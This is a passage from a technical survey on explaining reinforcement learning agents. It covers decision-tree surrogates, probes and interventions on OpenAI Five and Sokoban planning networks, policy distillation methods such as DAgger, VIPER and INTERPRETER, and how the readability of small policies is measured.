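| Lunar Lander (4 actions) | 8 named quantities | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the number of the action and rounds it, as if action 7 were halfway between actions 6 and 8. The numbers are only labels, so the result is often meaningless, for reasons that have little to do with the agents. Beechey and colleagues had already made a related point about Shapley values, that they can attribute the probability of a discrete action, but that adding up the actions themselves makes no sense.

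The table omits the A2C results for the two Atari games. These agents took the same action in every recorded state, which any surrogate can copy perfectly. This is a reason to examine an agent's behavior before its explanation.

A surrogate can also earn a high return without explaining the agent well. In Lunar Lander, a logistic regression derived from the DQN agent earned 198.4 per cent of the agent's return but chose the same action in only 73.0 per cent of states. The tree agreed with the agent more often, in 78.0 per cent of states, but earned only 45.6 per cent of its return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary, which is reasonable if the surrogate is going to replace the agent. Return is a poor measure of explanation, though, because a surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's return must be following a different policy.

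The Shapley values in *ReShap* don't contribute to these scores either. They appear as charts alongside the surrogate, but the fitting step does not use them, so the surrogate is fitted by ordinary distillation. Qian and colleagues also evaluated the full trees but printed versions cut down to three levels of questions, so readers don't see the trees that were scored.

### Do the Atari features have names?

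In Lunar Lander, the printed tree for the PPO agent is easy to follow. In one example, the lander has a vertical speed of −0.58 and is rotating slightly clockwise. The tree checks whether the vertical speed is at most −0.05, then whether the rotation speed is at most 0.02, and then whether the vertical speed is at most −0.1. All three conditions hold, so the tree fires the main engine. A reader can relate this to the task because the craft is falling and the engine slows it down.

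Applied to Ms. Pac-Man, the same method gives a tree of the same shape, but this tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08. The features are the 16 outputs of an image encoder, and nobody has established what any of them stands for, so the printed tree is simulatable but not decomposable in Lipton's terms. Qian and colleagues (2025) and the successor paper, *ReShap*, both list the features' unknown meaning as a limitation.

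Qian and colleagues also used a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, to put the trees' decisions into words. For Ms. Pac-Man, the explanation was that the agent chose action 7 "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold" while two other features stayed below theirs, with no mention of a ghost, pellet or wall. The researchers hope that models trained on both images and text will help them extract features with meanings.

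## Do named inputs make the inside of a large network readable?

OpenAI Five is a useful historical test of whether named inputs make a large network readable. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained it with PPO, and in April 2019 it became the first AI system to beat the reigning world champions at an esports game. Its inputs were quantities from the game, such as positions and health, rather than screen images, yet its developers still found it hard to tell what it was trying to do.

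### Sixteen thousand inputs and one memory

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists all the inputs each hero received at every step: 1,200 categorical values, such as the name of an item, and 14,534 numbers and yes-or-no values. They include the position of every visible unit, its health over the last 16 steps, its speed, whether it is day or night, and the time until a spell can be used again. OpenAI chose these inputs because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. It did not choose them to make the agent easier to explain.

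The network soon combines its named inputs into numbers that have no names. It turns each categorical value into an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and joins all the inputs into one long list. This list goes into an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that carries numbers over from one step to the next and updates them with each new observation. The LSTM has 4,096 units and holds 84 per cent of the agent's roughly 159 million parameters. Linear layers then compute the action probabilities and the predicted return from the LSTM's output. As in a network that plays from pixels, this last step is simple but works on unnamed numbers.

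The memory also limits what an attribution method such as SHAP can show. The agent's choice depends on the whole history of the game, while an attribution usually covers only the current inputs. If a hero stays away from a tower because of an ambush two minutes earlier, the current inputs may not explain the decision.

### Predicting the game from the agent's memory

Berner and colleagues wanted to know, for example, whether the agent was planning to attack a tower or just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They attached small networks to the LSTM and trained them to predict whether the team would win, how a hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game, and whether the hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building.

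Adding such a predictor can change the agent it is meant to measure. During training, a network's errors produce gradients, which determine how each weight should change. If a predictor's gradients reach the LSTM, the LSTM learns to store information that helps the predictor. OpenAI blocked the gradients from the wealth and building predictors, so these could read the LSTM's memory without affecting what it stored. The win predictor's gradients did reach the rest of the agent, but they were multiplied by a very small factor.

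The predictions still influenced the game despite the blocked gradients. A hand-written script used the wealth predictions to decide which heroes should buy items for the team. Before a match, another program used the win predictions to choose the heroes.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, describe how they trained such predictors, which they call hidden state decoders. The difficulty was that OpenAI Five learned from slices of about 34 seconds, so an attack planned a minute ahead would fall outside the slice. They solved this by giving each step a label that depends on the label of the next one:

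$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event, such as the fall of a tower, happens on the next step, and 0 otherwise. At the end of a slice, the decoder's prediction replaces the unknown next label. Raiman and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $1 - 1/900$. The agent acted 7.5 times per second, so the label is about 0.78 if the event is 30 seconds away and 0.47 if it is 90 seconds away. A high output therefore means the decoder predicts that the event will happen soon.

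They tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. The longer the agent had trained, the earlier the decoders could correctly predict an attack on a building. In the first game against the world champions, a decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, the decoder stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although they wrote "minutes" in the abstract.

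The results show that the LSTM's memory contained information about what would happen, but they are weaker evidence that it contained a plan. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and the agent could not have planned those attacks. A prediction of the team's own attack might likewise be based on the situation on the map, such as five heroes walking towards a tower. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their decoders with ones that received only the current inputs, which would have shown how much the memory added. They also did not change the memory to see whether the team would call off its attack.

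### Why a successful probe does not prove use

The hidden state decoders are probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers its units compute. The most common kind is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* explains that probes are kept simple because a weak model can predict the fact only if the information is already in the activations. This argument is less convincing for OpenAI Five's decoders, which had several layers and could compute more of the answer themselves.

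Even a perfect linear probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. For example, a Pong agent's encoder could pass on the height of the enemy's paddle while its decision-maker gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could then recover the height exactly, although the height has no effect on any action.

An intervention can settle whether the agent uses the information a probe finds. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers have to change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. In the Pong example, the probe would report a new height for the enemy's paddle, but the agent would move exactly as before.

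### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Planning ahead is valuable because the player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck and may make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with fully named inputs. For each of the 64 squares, it received one of seven labels, such as "wall", "box" or "box on a target". The agents that Taufeeque and colleagues trained received an image with one coloured pixel per square, which is almost as easy to read. Both groups trained their agents with IMPALA instead of PPO. Like PPO, IMPALA learns a policy and a value estimate together.

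All these agents have a network with three layers, and each layer runs three times before every move. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. Researchers can therefore look up what the network stores about a particular square.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores two facts about every square: the direction from which it will next enter the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Their linear probes, which used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, predicted both facts far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network had computed something about the future rather than simply copying its inputs.

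Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves such as "left, left, up". They used probes on the agent's activations to predict its move one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. These did only slightly better than probes that received the board instead, so they rejected the idea.

Their intervention used the probe's own weights. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and adding this list to the activations $g$ at a square shifts them towards that answer:

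$$g' = g + w_k$$

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8 per cent of cases. In levels with two routes for a box, it pushed the box along the longer one in 80.6 per cent of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

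The intervention could also help the agent. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box stands at the entrance to a corridor, next to a target. Pushing the box onto that target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent failed all 200 levels unless it had extra time to compute before its first move. When the researchers instead added parts of the right plan to its memory, it solved levels that it would otherwise have failed.

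### Probes that predict well but change little

These levels were made for the purpose, and each had a second route that worked. Taufeeque and colleagues tested interventions on difficult puzzles from a standard collection. They changed the activations just enough to raise the probe's score for a chosen answer to a set level, then counted how often the agent's action changed to match. In the table, "best case" means that an intervention counts as successful if at least one of the possible alternatives worked. The F1 score measures how well the probe predicts, and 100 is perfect.

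| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Actions changed, average | Actions changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box had a slightly higher F1 score than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing its prediction almost never changed what the agent did. F1 scores alone would therefore overstate the importance of the next-box probe.

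A failed intervention does not prove that the network ignores the information either. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations only at the square where the agent, box or target currently was, so the memory of other squares could still contain the old plan. The agent also usually resisted changes that would have made it push a box to a place from which the box could not reach a target. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it.

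### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's plan without probes by inspecting all 96 of its channels by hand. In 20 channels, a high number at a square means a box will move in a particular direction from there. Ten others do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 channels "path channels". Of the remaining 37, some hold the next action or the locations of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

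To test these labels, they erased the information the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network compute new values from the current board. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. Erasing the stored information in 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference in the number of channels does not fully explain the gap.

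Changing the channels directly also changed the agent's action as intended more often than changing them through a probe. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for the box channels, compared with 82.5 per cent for the earlier box probe, and in 53.2 per cent for the agent channels, compared with 20.7 per cent. The rate was lower for the agent channels because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was.

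According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely vary with the plan. This is the problem of correlated inputs, now inside the network. Probes are trained to predict well, so training need not favor a channel that determines the action over one that usually agrees with it.

Once the researchers knew where the plan was, they could study how the weights build it. The relevant weights form kernels, small grids of numbers that the network applies in the same way at every square. The process works roughly as follows:

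1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. Kernels extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

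The researchers tested predictions from this account. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes stayed active at once, as step 4 implies. When they multiplied the kernels that extend routes by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

Reading the weights also corrected explanations that had seemed reasonable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network compares several plans and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. The later study showed competing routes and the mechanism that chooses between them.

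The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's marks connect the box and the target sooner. It does not measure both routes and pick the shorter one, since the numbers in the path channels do not record a route's length. That would be another natural explanation, because each step slightly reduces the agent's reward. Someone who watched the agent play could not tell which explanation was correct, but Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

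They describe their work as a partial account. They analysed one network in detail, though they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others they had trained separately. The network has 1.29 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five. Its layout also made it easier to read, because each channel is a map of the board. The 4,096 units of OpenAI Five's memory have no such layout, and a researcher who knows the name of every input still doesn't know where in that memory to look for a plan.

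### A small PPO policy and networks with modules

A small network can still be hard to understand. The research group EleutherAI used PPO to train an agent to chop wood in Minetest, an open-source game engine for worlds made of blocks. The policy had only three convolutional layers, which look for patterns in small patches of an image. Its inputs were small greyscale images of the game rather than named quantities. The task was also simple, because the agent dug constantly and mainly had to walk forward and turn towards trees.

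The researchers first generated images that made the network more likely to turn left or right. These images suggested that it turns towards rough textures, which in this world are usually trees. They then showed it screenshots, and when they mirrored a screenshot, the direction it preferred to turn flipped. The network also turned towards trees at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings instead of darker, so it was not just following differences in brightness.

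The network's first layer detected edges and light and dark areas. The second and third layers each had a unit that responded fairly consistently to trees. The researchers calculated how the probability of turning depended on the third layer's tree unit, and found a strong effect in the expected direction. This calculation covers only small changes to the unit, so it is less direct than the Sokoban interventions, which changed whole plans. The researchers could not match many units in the second layer to anything they recognised, and reported that they could not fully understand the network.

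This policy had a recognisable unit for trees even though none of its inputs were named. OpenAI Five had thousands of named inputs, but its memory was unreadable. Named inputs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding recognisable quantities inside a network.

Another approach is to train a network so that it divides into parts that people can study separately. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) encouraged policy networks to use few, local connections. They used an algorithm to find modules, which are groups of units that work closely together. In simple grid worlds, separate modules emerged for moving along different axes, and the researchers checked their functions by changing the weights. A module is easier to examine than a whole network, but labelling its function doesn't explain how it works. The experiments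 also don't show whether networks for much harder tasks would divide as neatly.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, mostly receive ordinary text, such as instructions, web pages or computer code, but a very large network still decides what to do with it. Many also write out their reasoning before they act. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which sometimes corrects itself in its written reasoning. Such text is easier to read than the memory of OpenAI Five and can be useful evidence of why an agent acted, but it is still an output of the network and may leave out something that affected the decision.

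## Can a tree or a short program replace the network?

When nobody can read a network, researchers can train a decision tree or a short program to imitate it and then let the imitation choose the actions. They can also train a tree by reinforcement learning from the start, so that no network ever picks an action.

### Learning from the student's own mistakes

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to distil a policy. The trained network, or teacher, plays games while researchers record each state and the teacher's action. A standard algorithm then fits a simpler model, the student, to these pairs. CART, for example, grows a decision tree one question at a time.

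A good Pong network keeps its paddle close to the ball's height, so recordings of its play contain few states in which the paddle is far away. When the student plays, a small mistake can take it into states for which it has few or no examples, and its next mistake may be larger.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced around 2010, avoids this with a loop:

1. Let the teacher play, and record the states and its actions.
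2. Fit a student to the data.
3. Let the student play, and record the states it reaches.
4. Run the teacher on each of these states to find out what it would have done.
5. Add the answers to the data, fit a new student to everything collected so far, and return to step 3.

The data now include examples of how to recover from the student's errors. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on simple control tasks and simulated robots, and students trained with DAgger received higher rewards. However, DAgger relies on the teacher's choice of action in states the teacher may never have reached in training, and those choices may not be good.

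### States in which a mistake is expensive

DAgger gives every state the same importance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed a method called VIPER that weights each state by what a mistake there could cost:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected return if the teacher acts, and the second term is the value of the worst action. Suppose a paddle can only move up or down. While the ball is far away, the two actions might be worth 10 and 9.5, which gives a weight of 0.5. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, they might be worth 10 and −5, which gives a weight of 15. VIPER samples training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 30 times as often as the first. A small tree has only a few splits, and the weighting favors using them where a wrong action could lose the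 most return.

Bastani and colleagues constructed an environment with two candidate students to show why agreement with the teacher is a poor goal. One student disagrees with the teacher in only a tiny fraction of states but receives no reward, while the other disagrees much more often but receives almost the full reward. Plain imitation selects the first student, and VIPER's weighting selects the second.

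The weight is only an upper limit on how much value a mistake can lose. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −5, the weight is 15, but a student that picks the second action instead of the first loses only 0.1.

VIPER's trees played perfectly in a version of Atari Pong with named inputs, using fewer than 1,000 nodes (questions and endpoints). Bastani and colleagues found that these trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER's trees are much smaller, but argues that they still do not offer the best balance of size and performance.

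### What to do when the teacher is a PPO agent

VIPER needs the value of each action, but PPO's value network estimates only $V(s)$. Bastani and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of the action's probability, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, in place of $Q(s,a)$. If $V(s)$ is replaced by $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for the most probable action, a state's weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest. The weight is about 0.4 for a state with action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and about 4.6 for a state with 0.99 and 0.01.

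These weights measure how strongly the policy prefers one action, which may differ from how much the choice affects the return. A PPO agent can assign almost all its probability to an action that is only slightly better than the alternative, because training has rewarded that action many times.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tried weighting with log-probabilities instead of action values for PPO teachers and found no benefit. In Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same on average, contrary to VIPER's original results. The researchers suggest that log-probabilities may be poor estimates of action values. Their trees also used a different kind of question and a different size limit from VIPER's, so the weights may not be the only reason the results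 differ.

Kohler and colleagues (2025) distilled PPO teachers with behaviour cloning and unweighted DAgger. For DQN teachers, which, unlike PPO teachers, learn action values, DAgger with VIPER's weights gave the best results on Atari games, though with only five runs per method. Unweighted DAgger is therefore a reasonable default for PPO. The finished program returns a single action for each state, so it loses the action probabilities that PPO learned.

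### A tree that acts and a tree that describes

Once a distilled tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy, so it explains the agent's decisions accurately even where it differs from the network. The tree should then be judged by how well it plays. Engineers also have to repeat on the tree any safety tests they ran on the network.

A surrogate has a harder task than a replacement because the network still chooses the actions, so the surrogate gives a false explanation whenever it disagrees with the network. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) built surrogates for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in 13 Atari games. A program divided each image into connected patches of one colour, such as the ball or the paddle, and listed their positions and speeds. A decision tree then predicted the agent's action from this list.

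The tree's predictions were right 74.1 per cent of the time in Boxing and 98.7 per cent in Kung Fu Master, with the other games in between. Accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the games were. When the game repeated the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, accuracy in Seaquest fell from 93.2 to 66.2 per cent.

Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested the trees on new games, which differed from the training games in how many steps the agent waited before its first move. In Space Invaders, accuracy was 99.5 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent on the original set. They conclude that the tree had learned a general model of the agent. But Atari games without added randomness can play out very similarly, so some of the new games may have been close copies of old ones. With random repeats, accuracy on new games of Space Invaders was 65.3 per cent.

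A tree can also closely match the network's actions on visited states without using the same information. To test for this, Sieusahai and Guzdial trained a group of 100 trees, identified the objects with the largest Shapley values and replaced their positions and speeds with values from other states. The agent changed its action in 72 per cent of cases on average, with a low of 40.6 per cent in Asterix. This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it intervenes on the agent's input. They report no comparison with similar changes to less important objects, though, so some of the effect may come from the oddness of the altered images. They also tested the group of trees instead of the single tree that readers would see.

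A single fidelity score can hide complete failure on a rare action. If a lander fires its main engine in 3 per cent of steps, a surrogate that never fires it can still match the lander in 97 per cent of steps. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from an agent's recorded behaviour and measure how well the rules match that behaviour for each action. They caution that many global explanations come from a limited set of recordings, with no formal check on how well the explanations apply to new situations.

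### Training the tree itself

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue that distillation has a basic flaw: the policy people read is not the one that reinforcement learning optimised. Performance can drop sharply when the original policy is converted into a tree, a problem they call information loss. Training the tree directly would avoid this, but PPO improves a policy through gradients, and a tree has no useful gradients. If the threshold of a question moves slightly, most states still get the same answer, so the gradient is zero.

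Some researchers use soft decision trees, in which each question weighs many inputs at once and sends a state partly down both branches. These trees have gradients but are hard to read. Converting them to ordinary trees after training loses information again.

Topin, Milani and colleagues changed the task instead of the tree. In their iterative bounding Markov decision process (IBMDP), introduced in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), the agent can ask questions as well as act. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to classification and sets out the details. Each input has a lower and an upper bound, which start at 0 and 1 and narrow when the agent asks a question. If the ball's height is 0.7 and the agent asks whether it is above 0.5, the bounds become 0.5 and 1. The agent can then ask another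 question or make a move. A move resets the bounds to 0 and 1. A policy that chooses its next step only from the bounds is a decision tree, even if a neural network computed it during training. According to Marton and colleagues, the new task is harder to learn than the original, which has limited the method to very simple problems.

Their own method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary tree with PPO. When the tree chooses an action, each question gives a strict yes or no:

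$$\text{answer} = \text{round}\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - \tau)}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input that the question tests and $\tau$ is its threshold. If the ball's height is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the fraction is about 0.55 and rounds to 1, meaning yes. When PPO computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve, here about 0.25, so training can adjust the threshold. Throughout training, the policy is a tree that tests one input at a time.

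The value network can remain a large neural network because it does not choose actions. The tree still makes training less stable, since changing its first test can send every state down a different branch. To counter this, Marton and colleagues collect more experience per round as training progresses and average gradients over larger batches.

SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average and, in most environments, performed about as well as neural networks. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that they earned significantly higher rewards than other tree policies in several environments, especially Lunar Lander and a version of Pendulum with continuous actions. The method guarantees "no information loss" only in the sense that the tree people read is the tree that PPO trained. It does not guarantee that the tree plays as well as a network would.

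Interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) are also trained directly, and are intended for continuous outputs such as a steering angle. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022) found them competitive with deep networks in six domains, four of them difficult driving scenarios. It also demonstrated one on small physical robots standing in for 14 cars on a figure-eight track. The follow-up, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), acknowledges that harder environments may require larger trees that users struggle to interpret, though experts could still verify such a tree or read parts of it.

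### Tests that compare two inputs

In Pong, the most useful question is whether the ball is above the paddle, which an ordinary tree can only approximate. INTERPRETER, the method from the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues, therefore allows questions about the difference between two inputs. It works in four steps:

1. Remove inputs that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down.
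2. Add the difference between every pair of remaining inputs as a new input.
3. Distil the network into ten trees, one after the other, with the imitation loop, and keep the best.
4. Convert this tree into a Python program of "if" and "else" statements and merge redundant branches.

The first step matters because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this step cuts the inputs from 172 to 54. Without it, the computer ran out of memory on the largest games.

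For Atari games, INTERPRETER takes lists of objects and their coordinates as input instead of pixels. Programs with as few as 16 nodes beat their PPO teachers in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, and programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the teachers in six of eight games. Trees without the difference questions performed far worse than the teachers. On simulated robots, the programs matched the teacher for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Hopper and Walker2d, which have to keep their balance.

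Tennis was also too hard for a single program. Kohler and colleagues then distilled two programs of 32 nodes, one for when the player is above the net and one for when it is below. Together they scored better than a single program of 64 nodes.

A printed program for Pong has six "if" statements and scores 15.5 out of a possible 21. Some of its conditions are easy to understand, such as whether the paddle is more than a certain distance from the ball's height. Another subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences stay readable because they represent distances along one axis, but this difference combines two axes.

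A program for fertilising maize shows more clearly how a short, accurate program can mislead. The teacher was a human expert's rule, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser after 39, 45 and 80 days. INTERPRETER's program applied the same amounts in every state, so its fidelity was perfect, but it never tests the number of days alone. Its first test is whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. If "nitrogen" means the total applied so far, this difference is 27 − 45 = −18 on the day of the second dose and 62 − 80 = −18 on the day of the third. The program seems to have found an arithmetical coincidence that identifies both dates. A reader would conclude that the expert weighed nitrogen against time, when the expert considered only the number of days. The explanation was still plausible to an agronomist, who approved the importance that the program gave to each input.

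### Forty thousand small policies

Most papers test one type of readable policy, which makes it hard to tell which type is best. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies in 16 environments. They took the teachers from a public collection of trained agents and used 15 classes of student:

- linear policies
- ordinary decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
- trees that can test combinations of inputs, in the same five sizes
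- neural networks in four sizes, from two layers of 2 units to two layers of 16

They could not ask people to read 40,000 policies, so they measured two substitutes for Lipton's simulatability. The time a policy takes to choose an action stands for the effort of working through one decision, and its size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. A large tree can choose actions quickly and still be long to read.

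Speed depends on the software as well as the policy. In the 2024 tests of INTERPRETER, a program for Pong took about 10 microseconds per decision, while the same kind of tree in a standard software library took about 200. To compare policies fairly, Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each one, rewriting it as plain Python code that performs one operation after another, without loops or calculations on whole lists of numbers. Before unfolding, policies of the same class took almost the same time regardless of size.

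Their example is a linear policy for MountainCar, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its speed:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | $0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$ |
| Do nothing | $-0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$ |
| Push right | $-0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$ |

Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, a car rolling left at $v = -0.02$ gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. A car rolling right at the same speed gets −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. A person with a calculator can work out that the policy pushes the car the way it is already moving, which is how the car gains momentum.

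Small neural networks did best on the simple control tasks, and trees did best on Atari games. A neural network gave the best balance of reward and readability on Lunar Lander, and a tree did on Pong. Students almost always matched their teachers on the simple tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games.

Kohler and colleagues then trained a model to predict, from the properties of an environment, how readable its good policies are. The best predictor was the number of dimensions, or values, used to describe a state. It accounted for 81 per cent of the model's total importance scores for decision time and 36 per cent for size. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 dimensions, where solving the game meant scoring at least 14. None of the students solved Seaquest, which has 180.

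Dimensions and readability are linked partly because a linear policy needs more parameters when there are more inputs and actions. It has 126 parameters for Pong, with 20 inputs and six actions, and 3,258 for Seaquest, with 180 inputs and 18 actions, however simple the best strategy might be. The model also learned from only 16 environments, which differ in many ways besides the number of dimensions. In Seaquest, the submarine can run out of oxygen, and Kohler and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent cannot respond to this if the list of objects omits the oxygen level. A missing input could therefore explain part of the failure.

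The total of 40,000 also overstates the evidence on hard tasks. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control tasks and only 400 were for Atari games. PPO teachers were used only in the simple tasks.

### Can speed and size stand in for a human reader?

Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that these give results similar to those of earlier user studies, which found, for example, that decision trees are easier to follow than neural networks. This is a useful check, but nobody read the 40,000 policies, and agreement about broad classes of policy does not show that the faster of two particular trees is easier for a person to follow.

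The measures also equate some things that are very different for people. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, whereas most people can compare 0.763 with 0.969 at a glance but would need paper to multiply them. Renaming "s[0]" as "car_position" makes the code longer in bytes but easier to read. Neither measure accounts for whether an input has a name, so a tree over anonymous features gets the same score as a tree of the same shape over positions and speeds. The fertiliser program would score very well on both measures.

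Speed and size are still more informative than the usual count of nodes, because they measure a single decision separately from the whole policy and allow comparisons between trees and networks. They can rule out policies that are too long for anyone to read, but it takes studies with people to identify the policies that people understand. Neither measure covers the meaning of the inputs, which SCoBots, a related method, addresses by building the policy from human-readable concepts.

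### Does readability cost performance?

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a readable policy can be optimal. For any maze with $k$ obstacles in a space of $d$ dimensions, there is a decision tree that always takes the best route and has a depth of at most

$$O(\log k + 2^d)$$

The notation $O$ means "up to a constant factor". In a flat maze, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a fixed number of questions to the longest path. But the second term doubles with each added dimension, from 4 for a flat maze to more than a million for 20 dimensions.

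The proof shows that such a tree exists, but a training algorithm may not find it. Each question in the tree may also combine all the coordinates. Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and colleagues assume the result is interpretable because it is a tree, without evaluating this. The theorem refutes the idea that readability always reduces performance, but it applies only to mazes, so the failure in Seaquest does not contradict it.

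Simple policies sometimes outperform their teachers. In the 2025 study, only policies above a certain level of readability solved Pong, possibly because a small policy cannot copy the accidental details of its teacher's behaviour. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, found a similar gain in Lunar Lander when they distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (endpoints) and measured each tree's average reward.

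| Task | Teacher's algorithm | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 149 | 233 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −174 | −207 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 3,917 | 1,815 |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is an algorithm for continuous actions. On the two walking robots, the trees scored only about half as much as their teachers. The HalfCheetah result also conflicts with INTERPRETER, which succeeded there with far smaller trees, even though Ringer and Tokic based their distillation on the same method. It is unclear which difference between the experiments explains the conflict.

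A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read, so Ringer and Tokic prune it. Their most successful algorithm counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the reward stays above a limit. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, this reduced the tree to 32 leaves. The average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4, still above the usual threshold of 200 for solving the task.

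This loss seems small for a tree about one-thirtieth of the size, but the measurements are noisy. The standard deviation of the reward was around 90 even for the good trees. The trees with 33 and 31 leaves scored 194.1 and 168.2, both below the threshold, and an intermediate tree with 121 leaves scored only 136.8. The best result in such a series may be due to luck.

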